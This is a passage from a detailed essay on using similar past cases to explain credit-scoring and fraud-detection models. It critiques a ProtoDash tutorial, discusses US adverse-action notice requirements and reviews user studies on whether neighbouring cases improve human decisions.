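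For example, suppose three past cases, K, L and M, have similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 to the query. K and L are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, while K and M have a similarity of 0.30. ProtoDash selects K first and gives it a weight of 0.90. The result for L is then 0.85 − 0.95 × 0.90 = −0.005, and the result for M is 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.23. ProtoDash therefore adds M, although L is much more like the query. After ProtoDash recalculates and rescales the weights, K has 77% of the total and M has 23%.

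The tutorial presents this variety as an advantage over an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, which might return five people with the same problem. ProtoDash could return one applicant with few satisfactory accounts and another with heavy debts. The selected cases therefore need not be the five closest, and their weights don't measure similarity, although the tutorial describes the cases as the closest and the weights as degrees of similarity. The variety also comes from the applicants' features, not the network's calculations, which ProtoDash can't access, so two different cases may not correspond to two different reasons for a prediction.

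### An approved applicant with "practically no debt"

Applicant 8 is the tutorial's example of an approval. The code prints raw scores of −0.19 for "Bad" and 0.30 for "Good" but mislabels them as probabilities. Softmax converts them into a 62% probability of "Good", so the model was not especially confident. The table shows some features of applicant 8 and of the five cases that ProtoDash selected.

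| | Applicant 8 | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | – | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| External risk score (higher is better) | 82 | 85 | 89 | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 22 | 23 | 3 | 16 | 41 | 61 |
| Revolving balance as % of credit limit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Instalment balance as % of original loan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Instalment accounts with a balance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
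| Displayed outcome | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |

In the tutorial, the bank employee concludes that applicant 8 belongs to a group of approved people with practically no debt, and feels more confident about approving the loan. G5 does not fit this description, because they had used 59% of their revolving credit and still owed 72% of their instalment loans. The model predicted "Good" for G5 anyway, so it does not require low debt for a "Good" prediction.

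Even the zeros may not mean that the applicants had no debt. The original dataset uses negative codes for special cases. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), −8 means there were no usable accounts or inquiries. The tutorial's cleaned data contain no negative numbers, so the cleaning apparently turned these codes into zeros. Applicant 8, G1 and G3 each have an instalment account with a balance, which is hard to reconcile with an instalment debt of exactly 0%. In the original data, some applicants with one such account have the code −8 for this feature. The employee may therefore have mistaken missing information for zero debt.

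The displayed outcomes add no evidence that approval is safe, because the code considers only training cases that the model predicted as "Good", then displays that prediction in a row named after the real outcome. The model misclassifies about 26% of its training cases. If its mistakes were spread evenly, the chance that all five people repaid on time would be 0.74⁵, or about 22%.

This filter also prevents the method from doing what the toolkit's developers recommend it for. In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) describe a financial institution that wanted to know which features drove a decision and whether similar inputs produce the same decision. They recommend LIME or SHAP for the first question and ProtoDash for the second. But the tutorial's code discards every applicant who received a different decision before the search begins, so every similar applicant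 it finds will have received the same decision.

### A clean record as a reason for rejection

Applicant 1272 is the tutorial's example of a rejection. The model gives this person a 69% probability of "Bad", and ProtoDash selects five cases with the same prediction.

| | Applicant 1272 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | – | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| External risk score | 65 | 73 | 61 | 64 | 55 | 0 |
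| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 19 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| % of accounts never delinquent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Delinquency in the last year (7 = none) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | 5 | 0 | 1 | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolving balance as % of credit limit | 57 | 31 | 232 | 65 | 84 | 0 |

The employee concludes that the applicant belongs to a group of rejected people with similar delinquency behaviour (falling behind on payments), poses a similar risk, and should not get the loan. However, applicant 1272 has no delinquent accounts. On the scale for the last year, values of 5 or below indicate a delinquency, and 7 means the person was up to date and never delinquent. B1, which has 78% of the weight, has an equally clean record. They share a history of paying on time, which the data dictionary associates with lower risk.

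The tutorial's display of the data encourages this mistake. It gives applicant 1272 a value of 0 for months since the most recent delinquency, as if the person had just missed a payment. The original dataset uses −7 for people with no delinquency, and the cleaning apparently changed this to 0 as well. B4 has a value of 1 because this person fell behind a month ago. On this feature, the search treats a clean record and a very recent delinquency as almost the same.

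The tutorial also scores how similar each feature is, using exp(−difference/*s*), where *s* is the feature's standard deviation among the five selected cases. A single extreme case can inflate *s* and make the others look more similar to the applicant. Applicant 1272 and B1 differ by 8 points on the external risk score and have a similarity of 0.73, while applicant 8 and G1 differ by only 3 points and have a similarity of 0.59. The first pair scores higher because B5 has a risk score of 0, probably another missing value. Without B5, that pair's similarity would be 0.29. Likewise, having made five credit inquiries counts as 0.83 similar to having made none, because B3 made 66.

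The tutorial also explains the same rejection to the applicant with the Contrastive Explanations Method, which searches for a small set of changes that would reverse the model's prediction.

| Feature | Current value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| External risk score | 65 | 80.8 |
| Average months on file | 52 | 65.6 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.4 |

Together, the three changes raise the probability of "Good" from 31% to 60%. None of them involves delinquency, but this alone doesn't prove that the network ignores delinquency. The method can only increase values, and the share of accounts never delinquent is already at its maximum of 100%. Because it can't decrease values, the method also could not be used to test whether having fewer inquiries or a lower revolving balance would have reversed the prediction. The changes are not entirely realistic, since they give the applicant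 21.4 satisfactory accounts out of a total of 19.

### Testing whether the model uses a shared feature

An analyst can test whether a shared feature affects the model's prediction by changing it in the query and running the model again, without retraining. For the €4,800 transfer, the results might look like this fictional example.

| Change to the transfer | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
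| Time changed from 02:40 to 14:40 | 0.86 |
| Amount changed from €4,800 to €480 | 0.52 |
| Receiving account already known to the customer | 0.24 |

The hour hardly affects the score, although all five neighbours took place at night. The new receiving account affects it most, but the table of neighbours did not include that feature.

The employee in the tutorial could test the conclusion about debt by raising applicant 8's instalment balance from 0% to 72%. There is good reason to doubt that the prediction would change much. The tutorial also trains a logistic regression on simple rules, and this model reaches 72.6% accuracy on the test data using only 14 of the 23 features, which do not include the instalment balance. The neural network may still use the balance, but a model can evidently predict repayment just as well without it.

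Changing a feature to only one other value may miss its effect. If a model reacts only to amounts above €10,000, reducing a transfer from €4,800 to €480 won't change the prediction, so the analyst should try several values. Some features also have to change together. The credit data include two counts of inquiries in the last six months, one of which leaves out the last seven days. Changing only one of these counts would create a contradictory record and could hide most of the effect. The results apply only to the query, even if the test is done carefully.

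Another approach is to look for a shared description that fits only cases with the same prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) uses the same FICO data and finds similar cases through rules. In one example, an applicant satisfies a rule that also covers 700 previous cases, and the model predicts high risk for all of them. A rule qualifies only if every past case that satisfies it has the same prediction. The employee's conclusion about applicant 8 needs a similar check, because it would be much weaker if the model had also rejected many people with no debt.

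A rule built from the features that neighbours share can match every past prediction even if the model relies on different features. The same is true of a surrogate for a neural network. Changing the rule's features in the query and running the model again would show whether the model uses them.

### Features that predict an outcome without causing it

A feature can change the model's score without affecting the real-world outcome. In the tutorial's logistic regression, the largest coefficient is for the time since a lender last checked the applicant's credit report. The log-odds of "Good" are 0.77 higher if at least a month has passed than if less than a month has. For an applicant whose predicted chance of "Good" would otherwise be 50%, this raises it to 68%.

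A recent credit inquiry may be a sign that someone urgently needs money. Waiting a month until the inquiry is no longer recent doesn't remove that need or make the person more able to repay a loan. If applicants learned to wait, their scores would improve and the inquiry would become less useful for predicting default.

A randomised experiment is the most reliable way to tell whether a feature causes an outcome or is only a sign of it. Running the model again shows only how the model responds, and retraining it without certain cases doesn't help either. To find out whether high card balances cause default, a bank could offer a random half of its borrowers a programme for paying them off, then compare the two halves after two years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 borrowers in each half. The result would measure the effect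 of the whole programme, which might also change how people budget.

Without an experiment, the bank would have to compare borrowers who differ in their balances but are alike in everything else that affects both balances and default. Losing a job can lead to both higher balances and default, but the FICO data contain no information about employment or income. Two borrowers may match on all 23 features except their balances even though only one has lost a job, and a larger case base would not solve this problem.

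### Tracing the differences between two cases

The differences between a past case and the query can be as informative as the features they share. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method property appraisers use to value a house. An appraiser finds similar houses that have sold, then adjusts each price for differences in features such as size and condition. *Comparables XAI* takes these adjustments from a trained model.

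A path of hypothetical houses connects each sold house to the one being valued. The program fits a series of straight-line segments to the model's predictions along the path. It favours paths with few changes at each step, no repeated changes to the same feature, few reversals of direction, and steps that change the price by similar amounts. These preferences make the path easier to follow, but strengthening them makes it less faithful to the model.

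The paper's example screen begins with a house that sold for $600,000.

| Step | Effect on price |
|---|---|
| Living area reduced from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition improved from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to the city centre reduced from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |

The adjusted price is about $571,000. A second house, which sold for $710,000, gives $662,000 after adjustment. The average, weighted by similarity, is $620,200.

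The steps show the model's behaviour, even when it is strange. A gain of $44,800 for being 0.05 miles closer to the centre looks more like a quirk of the model than a fact about the housing market. The path is also only an approximation, since its steps add up to $29,200 but the model's predictions for the first house and the house being valued differ by $49,800.

The final estimate does not explain the model's prediction of $504,600 for the house. The estimate starts from real sale prices, and the model's predictions for both sold houses were too low. The estimate can therefore differ considerably from the prediction, though it may also be more accurate.

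Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 people recruited online, who estimated house prices or salaries and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Each person saw one of four displays: unadjusted cases, cases with a linear regression, cases with simple linear adjustments, or cases with the step-by-step path. People who saw the path made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges. The other three displays produced similar results. Two cases were better than one, but errors increased from three cases to four.

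The participants estimated true values, so the study did not test whether they understood the model. The path display also gave them a better estimate to copy. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the suggested price. Another soon stopped opening the detailed steps. Five property professionals liked seeing one change at a time because it matched their own work, but one warned that the hypothetical houses have no market prices and could add uncertainty.

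A bank could use similar paths for credit decisions, although the study did not cover classification. It could begin with B1 and change one feature at a time until the record matched applicant 1272, noting the model's score after each change. The order of the changes can affect how much each feature appears to contribute. If a high balance affects the score only for applicants with many inquiries, changing the balance first leaves the score the same, and the combined effect of both features is attributed to the later change in inquiries.

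### People infer more than an explanation supports

The employee's mistakes in the tutorial resemble those that real people make with other explanations. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, using the FICO data but presenting the task as a request for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: the contribution of each feature, the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and curves showing how the score would change with each feature.

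The nine participants usually understood what each explanation contained. When a question went beyond the explanation, they rarely noticed, and they filled the gap with assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the original score. All nine ranked the features by the shape of the curves and assumed that the curves also applied to other applicants.

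Showing the three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some participants thought one explanation confirmed what they had wrongly inferred from another. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not solve the problem either, because its answers never included the reason people's first inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation cannot support a conclusion, explains why, and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Neither study included similar past cases as an explanation. But a list of cases contains even less information about how the model uses each feature than these three explanations do, so people probably have to fill in at least as much themselves.

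### Can similar cases serve as reasons for refusing credit?

In the United States, both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give reasons for denying credit, as Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, so a lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, so a persuasive comparison with similar applicants is not enough. Regulators can revise both the regulation and its interpretation, so a lender has to check the versions in force when it sends a notice.

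A list of similar rejected applicants does not meet this standard, because it doesn't name any factor. Naming a feature that the applicants share would meet it only if the lender had established that the feature was a principal reason for the decision. If a bank told applicant 1272 that it had refused credit because of delinquency, that reason would be false.

The three changes from the contrastive method are better candidates for the principal reasons, since they affect the model's prediction. But the method cannot detect factors that would need to be lowered, such as too many inquiries or too high a balance, so it could miss a principal reason, and the official interpretation does not allow a lender to leave one out. Naming the external risk score would also tell the applicant little, because the score summarizes other information.

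The law does not require a reason for denying credit to be a cause of default. In the official interpretation's example, a lender must disclose a car's age if it was an actual reason for the denial, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender therefore needs to know how its model used each feature.

Other applicants can still serve as a comparison. For example, the official interpretation allows a lender to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The lender can also use the average of all applicants. Feature attribution methods for neural networks often need a similar reference point. When Modarres and colleagues tested two such methods on the FICO data, changing the reference applicant could alter an explanation as much as changing the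 applicant's own profile. The explanations varied less when the reference came from the ten most similar applicants on the model's decision boundary. A lender could use similar cases this way to work out its reasons, but the notice would still have to state the reasons themselves.

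## Do similar cases improve people's decisions?

A fraud analyst uses similar cases to decide whether to act on the model's prediction, unlike a lender, which has to explain a credit refusal to the applicant. Researchers can test whether the cases help the analyst's kind of decision by giving people the same decisions with and without similar cases and counting the mistakes.

Early researchers more often asked people what they thought of the explanations. In 2003 Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues built a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels, and people rated case-based explanations significantly higher than rule-based ones. Such ratings, like those Bridge and Cummins collected, do not show whether the explanations improve people's decisions.

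### When it helps to follow the model more often

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the model is right about a share *a* of the cases. If people follow a share *r* of its right predictions and a share *o* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The share *o* measures over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. If an explanation raises *r* and *o* by the same amount *d*, people's accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. The table shows the effect of following the model 10 percentage points more often.

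| Share of predictions that are right | Change in people's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 87% | +7.4 |
| 67% | +3.3 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 33% | −3.3 |
| 10% | −8.0 |

The last row could describe a bank where only one alert in ten is genuine. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore do well in an experiment with an accurate model but do harm at the bank. To help analysts tell genuine alerts from false alarms, an explanation has to raise *r* by more than it raises *o*.

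### Similar reviews and an accurate model

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to spot fake hotel reviews. The data contained 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that other crowd workers had made up. A simple linear classifier labeled about 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The similar cases were the genuine review and the fake review in the training set that were most like the one being judged.

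| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People who saw similar reviews without the classifier's prediction did not make significantly better decisions than people who saw neither. Lai and Tan point out that reading two more reviews takes effort and that judging how similar two texts are is hard.

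Adding similar reviews to the model's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 7.8 points, from 61.9% to 69.7%, but this could be only because the reviews persuaded them to follow the model more often. Always following it would have given an accuracy of 87%. If people followed right and wrong predictions equally often, they would reach 61.9% by following 66% of the predictions and 69.7% by following 77%. The same calculation works fairly well for the highlighted words. People who saw those followed 78.7% of the predictions, which would give an accuracy of 71.2%, close to the actual 72.5%. Participants did follow right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant in the group with similar reviews.

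Lai and Tan also showed one group randomly highlighted words, and this too made people follow the model more often. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated how much each explanation added beyond the prediction alone.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
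| Randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The similar reviews were barely better than random highlighting, so much of their benefit may have come from seeing any explanation at all. Showing another group two random reviews would have tested this more directly.

Guo and colleagues also ask how much an explanation could help in principle. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how a case's features relate to its outcome. This person learns nothing from an explanation, because the program calculates it from the case and the prediction. Real people lack this knowledge, so they can learn from the outcomes of similar cases.

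How much people can gain from help depends on how well they decide without it. People judging hotel reviews on their own did hardly better than chance, so they had a lot of room to improve. Guo and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. None of the explanations in that experiment contained much information that people's own judgments lacked, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Those explanations were not similar cases, but a bank could apply the same idea by first measuring how well its analysts decide without neighbours.

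### Examples that always support the advice

In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), 45 participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. A fictitious system advised them using rules the researchers had written, and its advice was wrong one time in three. One group saw examples, one saw the rule behind the advice, and one saw no explanation. Participants made 18 practice decisions with feedback, from which they could learn that the advice was sometimes wrong, and then 30 test decisions.

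The examples came in pairs. If the system advised a lower dose because of cold weather, the first example might be a similar day when a lower dose had been correct, and the second might be a hot day when a different dose had been correct.

People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, even when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy was the highest of the three groups, but the differences could be due to chance. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a moderate benefit. If examples only made people more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, and two-thirds of the advice was right, accuracy would rise by only a third as much as the rate of following advice.

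People could not have used these examples to spot bad advice, because every pair included a past success for the advice the system had just given, even when that advice was now wrong. Neighbours filtered by the predicted label have the same weakness.

### Neighbours that reveal the model's mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed participants the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, so the examples could count against the model. Thirteen people judged whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000, and thirteen others chose which of five professions an online biography described. Most participants had experience with machine learning.

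Each participant first judged 16 cases without help. They then judged the same cases with the model's prediction, seeing neighbours for half of them and feature attributions for the other half. The model's prediction was correct in 10 of the 16 cases.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Prediction and feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
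| Prediction and neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with neighbours than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have given an accuracy of only 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies, so participants must have reasoned about the cases. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (*p* = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (*p* = 0.07). Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory because the sample was small.

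Adding up their counts for the two tasks shows where the advantage over feature attributions came from.

| Explanation and prediction | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, model right | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Neighbours, model wrong | 78 | 38 | 34 |
| Feature attributions, model right | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Feature attributions, model wrong | 78 | 31 | 16 |

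When the model was right, people made 114 correct decisions whether they saw neighbours or feature attributions. When it was wrong, they made 34 with neighbours and 16 with feature attributions. Even with neighbours, they got slightly fewer of these cases right than they had when working alone. Neighbours helped mainly because people gave up fewer of their own correct answers.

Participants thought aloud, and many lost confidence in a prediction when they saw that the model had been wrong about both neighbours. This happened in 23 of the 78 decisions where the prediction was wrong and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants were correct in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong. This warning is another reason to include cases from outside the training set, where models make more mistakes.

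Some participants also learned from the neighbours which details mattered. One correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and so did the biographies of the two neighbours, both professors. Others relied on what they already knew, including one who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew some drivers earn a lot. Feature attributions sometimes interfered with such thinking, and one participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

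The experiment had no group that saw the prediction without an explanation, so it cannot separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the prediction. The researchers also deliberately included many of the models' errors. On ordinary test data, the models were right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If people had handled right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, their accuracy on that data would have been almost the same as the models', at 80.7% and 75.8%.

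### When people cannot judge the likeness

Neighbours can expose an error only if people notice how they differ from the new case. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph with an image classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. About half of the participants judged photographs from 1,000 varied classes, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

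| Photographs | Label and confidence | With three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Varied classes | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% |

On the varied photographs, the neighbours often made errors obvious. When the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, the retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. Most people know less about dog breeds, so when the classifier confused two that look almost alike, the neighbours made the wrong label seem correct. The decline on dogs was statistically significant. On the varied photographs, the researchers report a significant advantage for neighbours only over two kinds of heatmap, which mark the important parts of an image.

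The classifier was right about only a third of the test images, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than either group did on dogs. Half of the errors came from adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs, using the actual frequency of easy and hard images, people with neighbours did best on dogs too, with 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence score. Neighbours can therefore improve people's decisions when a classifier makes everyday errors but worsen them when someone is trying to deceive it. Fraudsters try to deceive a bank's model, so the bank should test its display on such cases separately.

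All participants, including those not shown the nearest images, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding the nearest images to random ones, and may understate the effect of showing examples compared with showing none.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute their results to a single cause.

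| Task | Model right | Cases shown | Compared with | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 87% | Nearest of each class | Prediction only | +7.8 |
| Insulin doses | 67% | A past success for each kind of advice | Advice only | Not significant |
| Incomes | 62.5% | Two nearest of any class | No prediction | +10.0 |
| Biographies | 62.5% | Two nearest of any class | No prediction | +11.2 |
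| Varied photographs | 33% | Three nearest of the predicted class | Prediction and confidence | +3.6 |
| Dog breeds | 33% | Three nearest of the predicted class | Prediction and confidence | −4.5 |

The gains on incomes and biographies look largest partly because the comparison group saw no prediction, so the gains include the benefit of seeing one. Measuring what neighbours add to a system that already shows a score requires a comparison with the score alone.

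People also use the cases differently depending on whether they see the model's prediction. Without it, they have to work out the answer from the cases. This failed with hotel reviews, but worked well in Liu and colleagues' study of insects when people saw the images as similar. If people see the prediction, they can use the cases to check the model, or just take them as a reason to agree.

People who saw neighbours did better on the varied photographs and worse on dogs, even though the classifier was right equally often in both tasks. Differences in error rates therefore can't explain this result, though they do explain why persuasion can help in one experiment and hurt in another. Participants knew more about the varied subjects, which helped them notice when a neighbour did not match. Knowledge can also make the cases unnecessary if a participant is already sure of the answer.

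The evidence is also inconsistent on which kind of explanation works better. Highlighted words did slightly better than similar reviews in the hotel task, while neighbours did better than feature attributions in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. They also cite earlier work in which examples were worse than feature attributions at helping people decide when to rely on a model. Displays of "similar cases" differ so much that a result for one may not apply to another.

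### Confidence, understanding and trust

People may feel they understand a model better without being able to predict what it will do. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to imagine buying a house with help from a model that classified house values as low or high. The examples were similar houses from both classes. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had answers from 86 participants.

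| Explanation | Felt they understood the prediction (1–5) | Felt more confident (1–5) | Score for predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 3.98 | 8.83 |

The last column comes from a test in which participants predicted the model's answer for another house. Seeing similar houses significantly increased people's confidence and their sense that they understood the prediction. Their test scores also rose, but not significantly. Seeing feature importance improved people's sense of understanding but significantly lowered their test scores. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that their test was too simple to reveal a benefit from the examples.

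Van der Waa and colleagues also tested understanding in a separate experiment with another 45 people. Examples did not help participants predict the system's advice or identify the factor that had decided it, though rules did help them identify the factor. People's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their results. A bank that asks its analysts whether the neighbours help would therefore learn little about whether the neighbours make them more accurate.

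Similar cases can also change how people judge mistakes they can see for themselves. Kenny, Ford and Quinn (2021) ran three studies with a network that recognises handwritten digits, with error rates from 3% to 60%. Participants judged right and wrong classifications with or without similar training images. An earlier paper from the same group, *Play MNIST For Me!*, described two experiments with 349 people. Participants who saw the training images judged the network's mistakes to be more correct than participants who did not see them. For example, if a network reads an untidy 9 as a 4, its answer may look more reasonable beside several 4s with the same shape. The earlier paper also reported that people trusted the network less when its error rate rose above 4%.

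This could help a developer who wants to know why a network made a mistake, but it is risky for an analyst, who might approve a wrong decision because the error looks understandable. Nobody in these studies had to act on the classifications, so the studies do not show how often that would happen.

Trust and accuracy can also change separately. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), a better choice of neighbours helped people spot errors but did not change their trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often with a neutral written explanation than with none, but the explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. The second experiment did not involve similar cases, but its results resemble those from the insulin task.

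### Do similar cases make decisions seem fair?

Two studies of perceived fairness found that people liked explanations based on similar cases less than the alternatives. Dodge uses both as evidence against showing such cases. The participants judged decisions that a computer had made about other people, rather than using a tool as analysts would, so the studies measured neither accuracy nor over-reliance.

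In the first study, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and insurance premiums. One of their case-based explanations described a previous customer with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. People considered the decision process less fair and less appropriate with this style than with an explanation of what would have changed the outcome. The difference appeared mainly when the same person saw several styles and could compare them, which an analyst who always uses the same screen does not do.

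The second study, by Dodge and colleagues in 2019, used predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. A typical explanation stated that the training set contained ten people identical to the defendant, six of whom had reoffended. Participants rated this the least fair of four explanation styles. Some objected that it gave little information about how the algorithm reached its answer. Others thought there were too few identical people, or that too few of them had the predicted outcome. One participant complained that the program had compared a defendant with only 22 others, just over half of whom had reoffended.

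That participant had a good reason to object. With 22 cases, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it is weak evidence for either outcome. A different explanation might have made the decision seem fairer without improving it. An analyst who can still overrule the model benefits from a display that shows when a decision is poorly supported.

### Evidence from specialists

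Most of these experiments used people with no special knowledge of the task. Specialists might benefit more, because they can recognise when a retrieved case differs in an important way, or less, because they already know what similar cases tend to look like. Experience may also affect how much people rely on a program. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare workers in which less experienced staff followed a program's risk scores more closely, while senior staff checked more for themselves.

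Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test on varied photographs with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups were very small, and none of the researchers worked without an explanation. They were also experts in how the explanations work rather than in the subjects of the photographs, whereas a fraud analyst usually knows more about fraud than about how the explanations work.

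Medical studies resemble the analyst's situation more closely. In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues tested a search tool that found images of tissue similar to a new patient's. Pathologists could specify which kind of similarity mattered, for example by selecting part of the image. They found its results more useful for diagnosis than those of a conventional search and trusted the tool more, and their diagnostic accuracy did not fall. The conventional search also found similar images, so the study did not test whether having such images improves diagnosis.

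*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) tested this more directly. Clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions with different kinds of help from a neural network. Seeing the network's probability for each possible diagnosis made them more accurate, but seeing similar images with known diagnoses did not. The probabilities gave clinicians a direct answer, whereas they had to work out what the similar images implied. Wrong advice from the network misled clinicians at every level of experience.

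Guo and colleagues used chest X-rays and patient records to estimate what similar cases could add to a physician's judgment. They compared four explanations of a model's predictions: two kinds of feature attribution, the nearest case with the same predicted label, and the nearest case with a different one. Both kinds of similar case contained more information about the disease than the feature attributions. But none of the four added much information beyond what was already in the physicians' decisions. The researchers used a set of rules to infer those decisions from written radiology reports, and no physician saw the explanations. A physician shown a similar X-ray might notice something that this analysis left out.

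For fraud, the closest evidence is the test with four analysts at Rabobank, which did not measure accuracy. To find out whether neighbours help, a bank could randomly show or hide them on real alerts and compare the analysts' decisions with the outcomes. It would also have to investigate some dismissed alerts to find frauds the analysts missed.

### AI models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use AI models as stand-ins. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, for 14 AI models. In the version of Chen and colleagues' experiment, each model judged 16 cases in each of 26 rounds, under three conditions: no prediction, a prediction with feature attributions, and a prediction with two neighbours.

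Kenny and colleagues checked whether the three conditions came out in the same order for AI models as for people, without expecting the models to match people's accuracy. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. On the income task, the correlation was positive for all 14 models and averaged 0.67. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, and for eight models the 95% interval was entirely above zero.

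This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human one. The human order is also uncertain. People scored 61.1% alone and 60.6% with feature attributions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.5 can mean either that an AI model only swapped these two conditions, or that it did better without any prediction than with neighbours, which would contradict the main result.

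On the biography task, the AI models were so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues therefore left this task out of their main analysis. The same problem will arise wherever AI models are much better at a task than the people they stand in for.

Kenny and colleagues also examined how many runs are necessary. Across the five experiments, 100 runs recovered about 93% of the pairwise comparisons that the same AI model produced with all its data. This measures how stable an AI model's answers are, not whether people would agree with them. They recommend using AI models alongside tests with people, for example to narrow down a list of explanations before a pilot study. A bank could use AI models to discard a confusing display early, but it would still need to test its own analysts to find out how often they accept a false alarm.

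## What to put on the analyst's screen

Most experiments so far compared showing similar cases with showing none, or with another kind of explanation. A few compared different ways of displaying similar cases, which is more useful to a bank that has already decided to show them.

### Typical cases or close ones

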